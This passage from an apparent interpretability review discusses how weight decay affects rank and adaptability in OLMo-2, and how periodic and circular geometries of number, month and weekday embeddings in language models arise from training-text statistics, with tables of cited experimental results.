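Short training cannot fully explain this, because Han and colleagues also found nearly full rank in the fully trained OLMo-2 model. Predicting text may use most attention directions enough that a weak penalty does not eliminate them.

Stronger decay did help the models adapt. Han and colleagues measured how well each one performed after further training on twelve tasks, including mathematical reasoning and medical questions. When the initial training used 20 tokens per weight, a decay of 1 gave the best average on the reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per weight, 0.3 was best:

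| Decay in OLMo-2, 140 tokens per weight | Loss on unseen text | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Worse than both others |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Best |
| 1 | 2.706 | Better than 0.1 |

The models that predicted text slightly worse were therefore easier to adapt. Since the experiments changed only the decay, they are good evidence that decay caused the improvement, but they do not show that lower rank did, because stronger decay had other effects too. It narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and made it easier to identify sentiment and topic from the model's internal vectors with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues describe these explanations as correlational. Testing the effect of rank would require lowering it without causing the other changes, as Mehendale and Chopra tried to do with their rank limits.

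### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Language models resemble modular addition networks more in the regular layout of their embeddings than in how rank changes. The embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe numbers as lying on a helix, which combines circles with a direction along which size increases. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the models it compared had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Embeddings of random word pieces spread their Fourier power much more evenly across frequencies.

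These waves do not require a network that can calculate. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same peaks in transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Writers use round numbers more often, so a single embedding dimension that records only this frequency would rise at every multiple of ten. It would contain a wave of period 10 but could not distinguish 13 from 17 if both were equally common.

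Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a peak in the Fourier spectrum from a layout that groups numbers by their remainder. They tested the grouping by training a linear classifier to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table shows the results of altering the training text of a transformer with 300 million weights.

| Training text | Fourier peaks | Score for the last digit |
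|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each passage | Yes | 45.0 |
| Passages only two tokens long | Yes | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | Yes | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw at the usual frequencies | Yes | Chance |

The peaks remained after every change, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. The grouping depended on the nearby words and other numbers. Architecture also mattered. An older type of recurrent network had larger peaks than the transformer but scored at chance, because variation unrelated to the remainder hid the pattern.

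Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, inferred too much from Fourier spectra. The warning is sound for number embeddings in general, but it applies less to Nanda and colleagues, who also deleted frequencies and measured how much worse the model's answers became.

The timing also differed from grokking, as the peaks and the classifier's score rose smoothly together during training on ordinary text. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, the result depended on how they split the numbers into tokens. Sums of up to nine digits, split into blocks of three, produced clear groupings under both optimisers they tried. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task contains modular addition. When every number was a single token, the groupings did not form, and the layouts varied with the optimiser and the random start.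 One of the two AdamW runs still grokked, so grokking addition does not guarantee the groupings.

### Circles of months

Language models represent the months of the year as a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words appear near one another. The theory concerns word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector and have no further layers. Training them approximately factorises a matrix M, whose entry for two words measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

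Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January goes with March as often as June goes with August. The block of M for the months is then circulant, like the features of Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines, so the embeddings consist of Fourier waves, with amplitudes set by the text. If the association between months falls off exponentially with time, the variance along the wave that completes n cycles per year is proportional to

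$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2},$$

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls to 37%. For σ = 1 and many evenly spaced dates, the yearly circle holds 59% of the variance and the half-yearly one 16%. Most of the layout thus lies in a few dimensions without any penalty on weights or rank.

In modular addition, the random initialization helps determine which frequencies a transformer keeps. The statistics of text, however, favour the lowest frequency, so different models should learn the same circle for calendar words.

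Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. They computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, with no weight decay, and the months formed a circle. They then erased all information about which months occur together. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words had preserved the circle, because "ski" occurs more often near December and "beach" near August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but a list of number words did not restore it.

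The experiment shows that text statistics can produce the circle without weight decay. The evidence about full language models is less direct. In Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, the months had nearly the predicted shape, but Karkada and colleagues did not retrain the model on altered text. Their result does not show whether weight decay sharpens the circle or removes weaker waves in such a model.

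The explanation also extends to other shapes. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, proved that if a group of symmetries leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries of that group's representation matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of entries in networks trained on group composition. The theory also explains why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Similar geometry can therefore come from the rule a network has to compute or from the statistics of the words in its training data.

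### Whether language models use the circles

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht and colleagues (2026) as showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle for the calculation. Finding a circle of weekdays in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model adds days by rotation, which is how a small transformer adds numbers.

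Gupta and colleagues tested the related assumption that positions between two days also have meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the internal vector for a weekday around the circle at constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the circle behaved like seven separate states. They found a similar pattern in two other models.

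Positions between the days did not appear to represent the time of day. Mentioning a clock time shifted the vectors towards the previous or next day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a vector along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of passages of ordinary text, the vectors clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

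The weekdays are therefore regularly arranged, but their order alone does not show that the model rotates anything. Showing that would take tests like those Nanda and colleagues ran on their transformer.

### The missing experiment

Experiments on language models have so far examined weight decay and layout separately. Han and colleagues varied weight decay and measured rank, but their tests of internal vectors concerned sentiment and topic, not circles. Fu and colleagues measured regular layouts, but their main comparisons changed the text, the architecture and the optimiser. With the same text, replacing the AdamW optimiser with Muon raised the transformer's score for the last digit from 72.1 to 85.4, so training details can affect how clean a layout becomes.

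One could test this directly by training the same language model on the same text at several strengths of weight decay, then measuring the circles formed by month embeddings, the number embeddings, and the weight norm and effective rank of the embedding matrix in each model. If text statistics are the main cause, the circles should appear even at zero decay. Stronger decay might still remove the faint higher frequencies and leave fewer dimensions.
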